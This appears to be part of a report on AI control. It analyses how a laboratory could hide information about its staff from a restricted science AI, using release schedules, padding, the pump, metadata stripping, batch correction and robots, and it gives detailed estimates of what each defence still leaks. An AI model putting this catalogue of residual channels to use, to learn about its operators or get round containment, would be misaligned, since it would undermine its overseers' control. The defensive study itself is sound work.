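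*Untraceable Electronic Mail, Return Addresses, and Digital Pseudonyms* (Chaum, 1981) introduced sorted batches as part of an anonymous email system. A computer called a mix collects encrypted messages of equal size, removes one layer of encryption from each, and sends them out in alphabetical order. Someone who watches all the traffic can't tell which incoming message became which outgoing one. The mix also has to discard repeated messages, because an attacker could otherwise trace someone's message by sending a copy of it and looking for the item that appears twice in the output.

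Chaum assumed that nobody could match messages by their content and that the mix could be trusted. He weakened the second assumption by passing messages through several mixes, only one of which has to be trustworthy. In a laboratory, the AI can always match results to its own requests, so a mix would hide only the order of the work.

The number of items in a batch can also reveal information. Chaum proposed that every participant send the same number of messages to each batch, including dummies if necessary. He acknowledged that this might use too many resources and suggested sending a random number of dummies instead, but warned that this could allow statistical attacks. An observer who compares many batches might notice, for example, that results from one instrument are missing whenever the batch is small.

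Constant-rate traffic padding applies the same idea to a continuous stream. The sender transmits one packet at every clock tick, using a dummy when there is no real packet to send. This method assumes that an observer can't tell dummies from real packets and that the stream doesn't stop when the real work does. Wei and colleagues found that the second assumption failed in a simulated computer that accessed its memory at a constant rate. The design hid the pattern of memory accesses, but the program's total running time still depended on its secret input. Their attack succeeded within three guesses 95.4% of the time, compared with 67.8% on a simulated computer without the protection.

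Dummy results are a further problem for a laboratory because they would mislead the AI about the science. If the laboratory labelled them as dummies, the AI could ignore them and count the real ones. The honest alternative is to hold back real results in busy periods and release them in quiet ones.

### A schedule that slows down when it fails

To set a fixed schedule, developers must know in advance how long the work will take. In *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels*, Askarov, Zhang and Myers (2010) proposed a defence for systems whose running times are harder to predict. The software predicts when each output will be ready and releases it at that time. If the output isn't ready by then, the software lengthens the interval between releases, usually by doubling it.

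Suppose the laboratory starts daily releases on a Monday, and each release must contain at least one new result. Saturday's release is the first to fail, so the interval doubles to two days. The releases on Monday, Wednesday and Friday succeed, but Sunday's fails because nobody has worked since Friday, and the interval doubles again to four days. Every four-day period contains at least two weekdays, so ordinary weekends cause no more failures, although a long Easter closure might.

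The AI learns something only when a release fails. A daily schedule that never adjusted could succeed or fail in any pattern, so it could leak up to 365 bits a year. If the interval doubles after each failure and never shrinks, there can be only about nine failures in a year, and their timing can reveal at most about 42 bits. In this example, though, the AI has already seen one failure on a Saturday and another eight days later. Those two failures also mean that it has to wait four days for every later result.

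Askarov and colleagues showed that schemes of this kind can keep the leak below any chosen limit if users accept worse performance. However, the limit applies only to the total amount leaked and doesn't control which secrets leak. Wei and colleagues tested predictive mitigation on 200 popular websites in the Chrome browser. It reduced their average success rate at identifying a website within three guesses to 10.7%, but they could still identify close to 9% of the websites more than 90% of the time.

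These tended to be sites with loading times near a point where the schedule doubled. Two sites that take 3.9 and 4.1 seconds to load are hard to tell apart, but if the schedule doubles at four seconds, an observer sees four and eight. The defence therefore made some inputs easier to identify, and it was difficult to predict which ones. A laboratory using this defence would have to watch for experiments that usually take just under or just over the current interval.

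### The pump

Kang and Moskowitz designed their pump, a device that passes messages between two computers, for a problem much like the laboratory's. A low-security computer sends messages to a high-security one and needs acknowledgements to confirm that they arrived. But if the high-security computer controls when the acknowledgements go back, a malicious program on it can signal secrets through their timing. If the program waits either one or two units of time before each reply, it can send 0.69 bits per unit of time. With an unlimited choice of waiting times, it can send almost 1 bit per unit.

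The pump sits between the two computers and stores messages in a buffer. It acknowledges each message once it is in the buffer, without waiting for the high-security computer to take it. The timing of the acknowledgements therefore doesn't depend on the high-security computer until the buffer fills up, so the pump also has to keep the sender from getting too far ahead. It does this by adding a random delay to each acknowledgement, drawn from an exponential distribution whose average it adjusts to match the high-security computer's recent speed.

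The receiver can still signal by changing its speed, but it has to keep the change up for many messages to move the average. Kang and Moskowitz estimate that this divides the worst-case capacity by at least *n*, the number of messages the buffer holds. If an acknowledgement takes at least a minute, a 40-message buffer would reduce the limit from 960 bits to 24 bits per 16-hour day. They consider three strategies for the malicious program and argue informally that combining them would not help much, so their estimate is less certain than the bucketing bounds.

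Later work confirmed that the pump reduces the timing channel but doesn't eliminate it. *Verification and Control of Partially Observable Probabilistic Real-Time Systems* (2015) modelled a high-security program that uses the pump to send one secret bit. The low-security side was more likely to guess the bit correctly when the program sent more messages or used more widely separated delays, but both slowed communication. *Covert channel detection using Information Theory* (2011) objects that the pump also slows honest users, while Kang and Moskowitz say it barely affects performance when nobody is sending covert signals. Their pump matches the sender's average speed to the receiver's, so honest users should lose little speed over a long period, but an individual message may wait even when the buffer has room.

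In a laboratory, a pump could confirm that the AI's requests had arrived without revealing when anyone looked at them. The average delay would still reveal how busy the staff had been lately, since it follows their speed. It also doesn't solve the main problem, because a science AI needs results and the pump returns only acknowledgements.

### Keeping other people's work out of the delays

Hiding the staff's finishing times doesn't necessarily hide how much work other customers send. Fixed time slots would hide it, but they would make waits longer.

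When an instrument spends 30% of its time on the AI's requests and 50% on other people's, a job in a single shared queue takes five hours on average, including the hour it runs. If the laboratory instead reserves 40% of the instrument's time for the AI and 60% for everyone else, and each share works like a slower instrument with its own queue, a job takes ten hours on average for both groups. The instrument does the same amount of work as before, but it sometimes sits idle while samples wait.

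Kadloor and colleagues designed two scheduling methods that developers can adjust to get more privacy in exchange for longer delays. "Accumulate and serve" collects jobs for a while before processing them, which blurs their arrival times. "Proportional TDMA" assigns processing time to users in advance but avoids the lost capacity of ordinary fixed slots.

A laboratory should also decide what sizes of request it will accept before it chooses a scheduling rule, because the best rule depends on them. Gong and Kiyavash report that if an attacker can send extremely small jobs, taking turns is the most private of the rules that never leave the server idle while jobs are waiting. If all jobs have to be the same size, flexible time slots are better for hiding a user who sends few jobs. A separate instrument for the AI would avoid the problem, and the AI's jobs would take only 1.4 hours on average,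 but the instrument would be idle 70% of the time.

### What the delays cost in experiments

Every defence that delays results also slows the AI's cycle of experiments. Suppose each round takes six hours of laboratory work and the AI needs the result before designing the next. The imaginary laboratory is open for 16 hours on weekdays, so it can run two rounds a day, or 40 in four weeks.

To hide weekends completely, the laboratory could return every result at 23:00 three days after the request. The result of a request sent late on Friday would arrive on Monday night, and the result of one sent late on Tuesday would arrive on Friday night, even if the staff finished the work on Wednesday morning. The developers would also have to give the AI the same request quota every day, because an AI allowed to send 40 requests on five days out of seven already knows the length of the working week.

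| When results return | Rounds in four weeks | What the AI can still detect |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as they are ready | 40 | Individual finishing times |
| After a random delay of up to two hours | 40 | Shifts, nights and weekends |
| At 23:00 on working days | 20 | Weekends and holidays |
| Exactly three days after the request | 9 | Closures longer than two days |
| Exactly four days after the request | 7 | Closures longer than three days |
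| Exactly ten days after the request | 2 or 3 | Closures longer than nine days |

The random delay doesn't reduce the number of rounds here because two eight-hour cycles just fit into the working day. The longer waits work only if the staff have enough spare capacity to clear the backlog after a closure. Without that capacity, a single week of illness could make results late for months.

If the AI sent 40 requests and then waited three days for the answers, the laboratory would be busy less than half of the time. Running three separate series of experiments, each one day behind the last, would fill the gap and restore the number of results, but each series would still get feedback only nine times in four weeks. Such infrequent feedback matters a great deal for a search in which each experiment depends on the one before, though little for a broad survey of enzymes.

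Added delays matter less when the work is already slow. The GPT-5 protein project took six months for six rounds. Holding each round's results for three extra days would have added at most 18 days, or about 10%.

Some samples can't wait that long. Suppose an enzyme loses half its activity every day, and the AI gets an odd reading and requests a second measurement from the same tube. After three days, only an eighth of the activity is left. The laboratory could let the AI include conditional instructions in the original request, such as "if the yield is below 20%, measure again after an hour". Laboratory software would act on them immediately and release both readings on schedule. The AI would have to anticipate what might go wrong, but the sample would still be usable for the second measurement.

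### What fixed schedules leave exposed

Even a well-designed schedule sometimes fails, for example when a technician drops a tube and the laboratory has no result to send on time. The laboratory could repeat the experiment and send the result late, or send a code that means "no result". The AI could infer from either that something went wrong. If 1% of results are missing, the pattern can carry about 0.08 bits per request. Using a single code for all failures would at least hide whether the cause was a dropped tube, a refusal or a broken instrument.

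Batch size can also leak information, which is easy to overlook. A daily batch of 0 to 40 results can carry up to 5.4 bits, and a run of small batches might reveal that somebody is ill. Releasing the same number every day closes this leak, but the laboratory needs a reserve of finished results. To keep releasing 28 results a day through a two-week closure, it would need about 400 in reserve. If it always released the oldest first, every result would be two weeks old when released, throughout the year.

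Holidays are the hardest facts to hide, because the delay used all year must be long enough to cover the longest closure. Developers might reasonably decide to let the AI see that closure. They could also stop the AI during the closure and restart it afterwards, if nothing in the new data showed how much time had passed.

That last condition is hard to meet, since the data can also contain times. A release schedule doesn't remove dates from file names or hide the exact incubation times that GPT-5 received. Measurements can also reveal how much time has passed. If a reagent weakens by 1% a day, the AI could estimate from its strength how long ago somebody prepared it. If a plate meant to incubate for 20 hours is left from Friday noon until 8:00 on Monday, it incubates for 68 hours. A product that builds up steadily would reach 3.4 times the expected amount, and the AI could infer from the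 yield that the plate had sat over a weekend, however long the laboratory waited before sending the result.

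## Removing operators from the data and from the laboratory

If a yield can show that a plate sat over a weekend, developers have to remove clues about operators from the results themselves as well as from their timing. They can delete the fields that describe the operators, change who does which job, correct the measurements before the AI sees them, or replace some of the operators with robots. Most of these methods were designed to produce cleaner data or protect patients' privacy, so they don't always suit keeping an AI from learning about laboratory staff.

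### Stripping and rewriting metadata

Hospitals that share medical images already have detailed rules for removing names. NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2026b* (2026), part of the DICOM standard, lists hundreds of fields and gives an action for each, such as deleting the field, emptying it, filling it with a dummy value, or replacing an identifier with a new one. Under the basic rules, software removes or replaces the operators' names, the scanning station's name and the acquisition times.

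The new identifiers have to be consistent across related files so that images from the same examination stay grouped together. Hospitals can choose to keep more than the basic rules allow. If they keep the device's identity, for example, they also keep its calibration dates, which could show when somebody serviced it. The Cancer Imaging Archive values this flexibility because it preserves information for quality control and analysis, and the information would be useful to a science AI for the same purposes.

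Copies of a deleted value can survive elsewhere in the file. NEMA warns about a field that stores the original values of altered fields, digital signatures that include the signer's certificate, and text in the image itself. It also warns that cleaning the listed fields doesn't make the file anonymous.

Developers can either remove the fields they know are risky or keep only those they know are safe. The first approach fails when a manufacturer adds a field nobody expected. The second takes more work and may discard something useful, but it suits a restricted science AI better because the laboratory decides what to send. In the imaginary laboratory, the permitted fields could be the request number, the measured values to a fixed number of decimal places, and the quality flag. This list would have excluded the date in the identifier of ENCODE's sequencing file.

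If the AI needs to know which results belong together, the laboratory can replace the technician's name with a code. A permanent code is hardly better than a name, since it links all of that person's results. A new random code for each day's batch removes most of the benefit of averaging. In the earlier turnaround example, it would cut the AI's accuracy from 99% to 65%. But an AI could still match codes from different days if a technician's work had a distinctive enough pattern, such as the slope that slow pipetting leaves across a plate.

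### Assigning operators at random and averaging their readings

Suppose the laboratory's software picks a technician at random from both shifts for every job. The results still show each technician's habits, but the AI can no longer direct an improper request to the unquestioning technician by sending it in the evening or disguising it as that person's usual kind of work.

Random assignment also improves the science, because it tends to spread each technician's influence over all the treatments. It can fail by chance in a small experiment. If two technicians each take six of 12 samples at random, and half of the samples are treated, one technician will get at least five of the six treated samples about 8% of the time. The software should therefore divide each treatment evenly among the technicians and randomize only which samples each person gets. This requires every technician to be able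 to do every kind of job, and some samples will wait for the other shift.

The laboratory can go further by having several people measure the same thing and returning only the average. In the earlier example, technicians' average yields differed with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and random scatter had a standard deviation of 4. If four randomly chosen technicians contribute to each average, the AI needs about five times as many results to notice one person's influence. If all eight contribute one reading each, the mix of people never changes, so the AI can't tell from the average who took which reading. One person's absence would typically shift the average by only about 0.3 points, while the remaining scatter would be about 1.5. However, with eight readings per result, the laboratory's 40 daily jobs would produce only five results.

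There is some evidence that variety of this kind makes findings more reliable. *Automated Home-Cage Testing as a Tool to Improve Reproducibility of Behavioral Research?* cites estimates that between 50% and 90% of findings from animal research can't be reproduced. *Reproducibility of preclinical animal research improves with heterogeneity of study samples* (Voelkl, Vogt and colleagues, 2018) reports simulations based on 440 studies of treatments for stroke, heart attack and breast cancer in animals. Spreading the same number of animals over two to four laboratories raised by up to 42 percentage points the chance that a study's margin of error included the true effect. Within a single laboratory, larger samples made the estimates less accurate.

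Voelkl and colleagues varied the laboratory rather than the person, so their result may not fully apply to technicians. In *Do multiple experimenters improve the reproducibility of animal studies?*, von Kortzfleisch, Ambrée and colleagues (2022) describe the same reasoning, that if strict standardization contributes to poor reproducibility, researchers might do better to vary conditions deliberately.

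### The correction model behind ComBat

Developers can also try to subtract the operators from the measurements. *AutoComBat* includes the operator's methodology and the time of day among the causes of batch effects, so a correction for batches should remove some traces of people. ComBat, the program that made the mouse ENCODE samples group by tissue, is one of the most common tools for this. *Alternative empirical Bayes models for adjusting for batch effects in genomic studies* gives its model, which for one gene in one sample from batch *k* is

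*y* = *α* + *βx* + *γ*ₖ + *δ*ₖ*ε*.

Here *α* is the gene's overall activity, *x* records the sample's condition (such as 1 for treated and 0 for untreated), and *β* is the effect of that condition. The batch adds a shift *γ*ₖ and multiplies the random error *ε* by *δ*ₖ. ComBat estimates these quantities, subtracts the shift, and divides the remaining error by *δ*ₖ. For example, suppose a sample's expected value is 50, but its batch reads 3 points high and has twice the normal scatter. If the sample reads 59, ComBat subtracts the shift to get 56, then halves the remaining 6-point error to 3, giving a corrected reading of 53.

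In a small batch, the estimated shift for any single gene is unreliable, so ComBat moves each gene's estimate towards the batch's typical shift across all genes.

The correction can work very well. Murchan, Ó Broin and colleagues (2024), in *Deep feature batch correction using ComBat for machine learning applications*, trained networks to recognise which of 14 sites had supplied slides of colon tumours. The average AUC was 0.960 before correction and 0.506, or about chance, afterwards. The AUC for predicting a genetic feature of the tumours hardly changed, at about 0.67. Adjusting only the colours failed to hide the site, as it had for Howard and colleagues.

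That shows only that one kind of network failed to find the site. Hu, Lucas and colleagues (2024) point out in *DeepComBat* that ComBat corrects each measurement separately, so a program that looks at relationships between measurements may still detect the batch. For example, if a technician's two readings of a sample always agree, correction could give each reading the same average and spread as everyone else's, but the two would still agree.

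Experience with tumour slides also suggests caution. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports that the comparison that found none of 20 networks fully robust also found that they still did worse at some centres after colour adjustment and batch correction were combined. Some differences between centres arise before a sample reaches the laboratory. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) lists surgical technique as one source, and a correction based on the technician's name would not remove its effect.

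### When operator and treatment coincide

Batch correction can't fix a design in which batches and groups coincide, as in the mouse ENCODE dispute. If one technician prepares all the treated samples and another prepares all the untreated ones, no calculation can separate the treatment's effect from the difference between the technicians. *Risk-conscious correction of batch effects* warns that false findings may dominate in such a design, since batch differences are typically larger than real ones and researchers tend to follow up the genes with the largest differences.

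A partial overlap is more misleading because the software still produces a result. Researchers can specify which samples received which treatment so that ComBat preserves the difference between the groups. Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015), in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences*, show that this can greatly exaggerate confidence in the results of later analyses. ComBat's estimate of a batch's shift always contains some error, and subtracting it moves every sample in the batch by the same wrong amount. If one batch contains mostly treated samples and another mostly untreated ones, the errors push the groups apart or together. A later test that treats the corrected samples as independent doesn't account for this shared error.

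They measure the damage with an effective sample size. A batch with *a* treated and *b* untreated samples contributes

1/(1/*a* + 1/*b*),

and the contributions add up across batches. Suppose one technician handles one treated and five untreated samples, and another handles five treated and one untreated. Each batch contributes 5/6, for a total of about 1.67. A test that ignores the batches uses the overall totals of six and six, which give 3. The true variance of the estimated effect is therefore 1.8 times what the test assumes. In a large experiment with the same proportions, a test that should raise false alarms 5% of the time would do so about 14% of the time. Collecting more samples doesn't help unless the proportions improve. If every batch contains only one group, the effective sample size is zero.

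Nygaard and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment that compared a multiple sclerosis drug with a generic version. Several of its batches contained only one of the two drugs. When the team used ComBat to correct the data while preserving the treatment groups, 2,011 genes appeared to differ between the drugs. When the team left the data uncorrected and included the batch in the statistical test, only 11 did. The original researchers prepared their data differently, so the 2,011 isn't their figure.

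The effect was smaller in an example from the original ComBat paper, where the batches were only slightly unbalanced. The number of significant measurements fell from 1,003 to 377, but the overall pattern of results didn't suggest a huge problem. By the formula above, this design lost only about 5% of its effective sample size.

### Whether the AI should know the batch

Nygaard and colleagues recommend a balanced design or, failing that, an analysis that accounts for batch. *Overcoming the impacts of two-step batch effect correction on gene expression estimation* calls such an analysis a one-step method, whereas two-step methods clean the data before analysing them. An AI needs to know which samples belong to which batch to use a one-step method, so it cannot use one if developers hide the batches.

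*AI-Based Prognostic Risk Stratification of Adult-Type Diffuse Glioma Patients from H&E-Stained Slides* describes a tight cluster of brain tumour slides, mostly from patients whom the AI model expected to live longer. All the slides in the cluster came from one institution and had distinctive staining, so the researchers concluded that staining was the most likely cause of the cluster. Without the institution's name or a code for it, they might have mistaken the staining for a sign of a less dangerous tumour.

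This conflict between secrecy and sound science largely disappears in a balanced design. If every technician handles the same proportion of each treatment, the estimate of the treatment's effect is independent of the estimates of the technicians' shifts. The laboratory can then remove those shifts from the data before the AI sees them, which hides the batches without biasing the comparison.

However, an AI that plans its experiments in rounds will tend to upset this balance, because the enzymes and the reagents both change from week to week. The laboratory can compensate by including the same standard samples in every batch and using them to estimate each batch's shift. In the GPT-5 protein project, the AI's mixtures took up 312 of the 384 wells on a plate, which left up to 72 (19%) for standards and controls.

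Correcting the data first also requires someone to decide which differences to preserve. If a property nobody listed later matters to the AI's work, the correction may already have removed part of it. After Murchan and colleagues corrected their slides, the networks also became worse at predicting patients' race and response to treatment. That was desirable if the networks had been using the hospital as a shortcut, but the correction would also have weakened any real difference between the hospitals' patients.

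A careless correction can create a new clue. The simplest method subtracts each batch's average from its readings, so every corrected batch averages exactly zero. Suppose the eight technicians each produce five of the day's 40 results, and the results have a standard deviation of 4 points. The AI could search all 658,008 possible groups of five for those that average zero. If the readings had six decimal places, the real batches would probably be almost the only matches. With two decimal places, more than a thousand false groups would match equally well. ComBat's adjusted estimates don't usually make the averages exactly equal, which also weakens the clue.

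Recalculating the correction for each new batch would slightly change the old results, and the AI could study those changes. *iComBat*, an incremental version of ComBat, would suit a laboratory that keeps producing data.

Meaningless batch codes avoid many of these problems because the AI can do its own one-step analysis. The AI can still use the codes to tell which results belong together, how large each batch is, and how any two batches differ, which is the codes' scientific purpose. If each code covers one technician's work for one day, the AI gets a small sample of that person's technique, unmixed with anyone else's. If a code covers several people's work, the AI can infer less about them but can also correct the data less.

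The developers could instead give the batch labels to a separate statistics program that they control. The AI would ask for a comparison, and the program would include the batch in its analysis and return only the estimated effect and its margin of error. The AI could still infer something about the layout from that margin, which would be about 34% wider than in a balanced design in the example with one and five samples. A larger drawback is that the AI couldn't explore the raw readings for patterns it hadn't thought to ask about. This still seems the best compromise for experiments that can't be balanced, since the AI gets a sound answer without a record of whose samples went together.

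### What robots remove and what people still do

Robots can keep many traces of operators out of the data, which leaves less to correct afterwards. In the GPT-5 project, for example, a technician's pipetting speed could not cause a slope in the measurements across a plate, because robots did the pipetting. Smith and colleagues do not report in the main text how often people had to step in, but they describe several tasks that people did besides loading the machines.

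Ginkgo's staff wrote all the programs that ran the robots. They grew the bacteria for the cell extract, tested stock solutions by hand, and used manual tests to choose the dispensing settings for different liquids. They also retested some of the best mixtures by hand in small tubes.

People also investigated failures. Two of the 480 plates had serious design errors, both made by GPT-5. In one, GPT-5 had exceeded the permitted volume, and the team changed the checking software so that this couldn't happen again. In the other, a unit conversion error left every well with only glucose and ribose, and no protein formed. If an AI sees a new rule appear after one of its mistakes, it has evidence that something outside it noticed the mistake.

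Robots greatly reduce how much an AI could learn about who did what. In the imaginary laboratory, identifying the technician for each of 200 jobs a week could take up to 600 bits. If robots did those jobs and people did only ten supporting tasks a week, the limit would be 30 bits. But each supporting task can affect far more data than one of those jobs. At the 5 microlitres per well used in the GPT-5 project, a litre of cell extract would supply about 520 plates, or nearly 200,000 wells. An AI could easily detect a change of extract, but it would learn about only one person's work on one occasion.

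Automated measurements aren't always more consistent, either. After staff improved the stock solutions, 90% of the initial plates in the GPT-5 project had a typical scatter below 30%. For the six best mixtures, the standard deviation of repeated measurements was 6–10% of the average in tubes prepared by hand and 3–74% in the robots' small-well plates. The containers supplied different amounts of oxygen and there were few samples, so this isn't a fair comparison between people and robots. But it shows that an automated laboratory can still have a lot of unexplained variation, which an AI would have reason to investigate.

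Some of that variation comes from how people organize the machines. When the GPT-5 laboratory was busy, incubations that should have lasted 20 hours sometimes took up to 30. Staff or software instead gave some plates six hours with shaking, depending on which instruments were free. The data therefore reflect other customers' demands even if no technician touches the plate. Repairs and software updates can also leave traces. If an engineer recalibrates a robot every second Tuesday, the readings may jump on those days, and if programmers release new versions only on weekdays, changes in technique will also occur only on weekdays. The automated hospital laboratory in Lausanne still had weekend delays because people read the plates.

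Quality checks change in a similar way when a program runs them. A program that rejects every yield above 80% can't reveal that a technician is tired or has just read a new paper. But the threshold still reflects somebody's opinion about which yields are plausible, and it is easy to find because the program applies it the same way every time.

Automation also affects the other defences. Smith and colleagues say that reagents and consumables, rather than staff, account for most of the cost of experiments in autonomous laboratories, so extra readings to hide individual technicians would be expensive. They would also be less necessary, because robots would do most of the work.

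| Defence | Channel it closes | What remains | Cost to the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending only permitted fields | Names, recorded times and machine numbers | Traces in the measurements and in reply times | Loss of useful details, such as real incubation times |
| A new code for each batch | Direct links between one person's batches | Grouping within a batch, and habits that recur under different codes | Very little |
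| Balanced random assignment | The AI's control over who gets a request | Each technician's habits | Staff must be able to do every job, and some samples wait |
| Averaging one reading from every technician | Differences between individual readings | Absences and changes of staff | Eight readings per result in the imaginary laboratory |
| Batch correction before release | Each batch's average shift and spread | Relationships between measurements | Lost or false effects if the design is unbalanced |
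| A separate statistics program | Batch labels and raw readings | Hints in the margin of error | The AI can't explore the raw data |
| Robots | Most pipetting habits and many sample mix-ups | Restocking, repairs, software changes and human timetables | Equipment, and a narrower choice of experiments |
| Fixed release times | Individual finishing times | Long closures, and signs of delay in the measurements | Fewer rounds of experiments |
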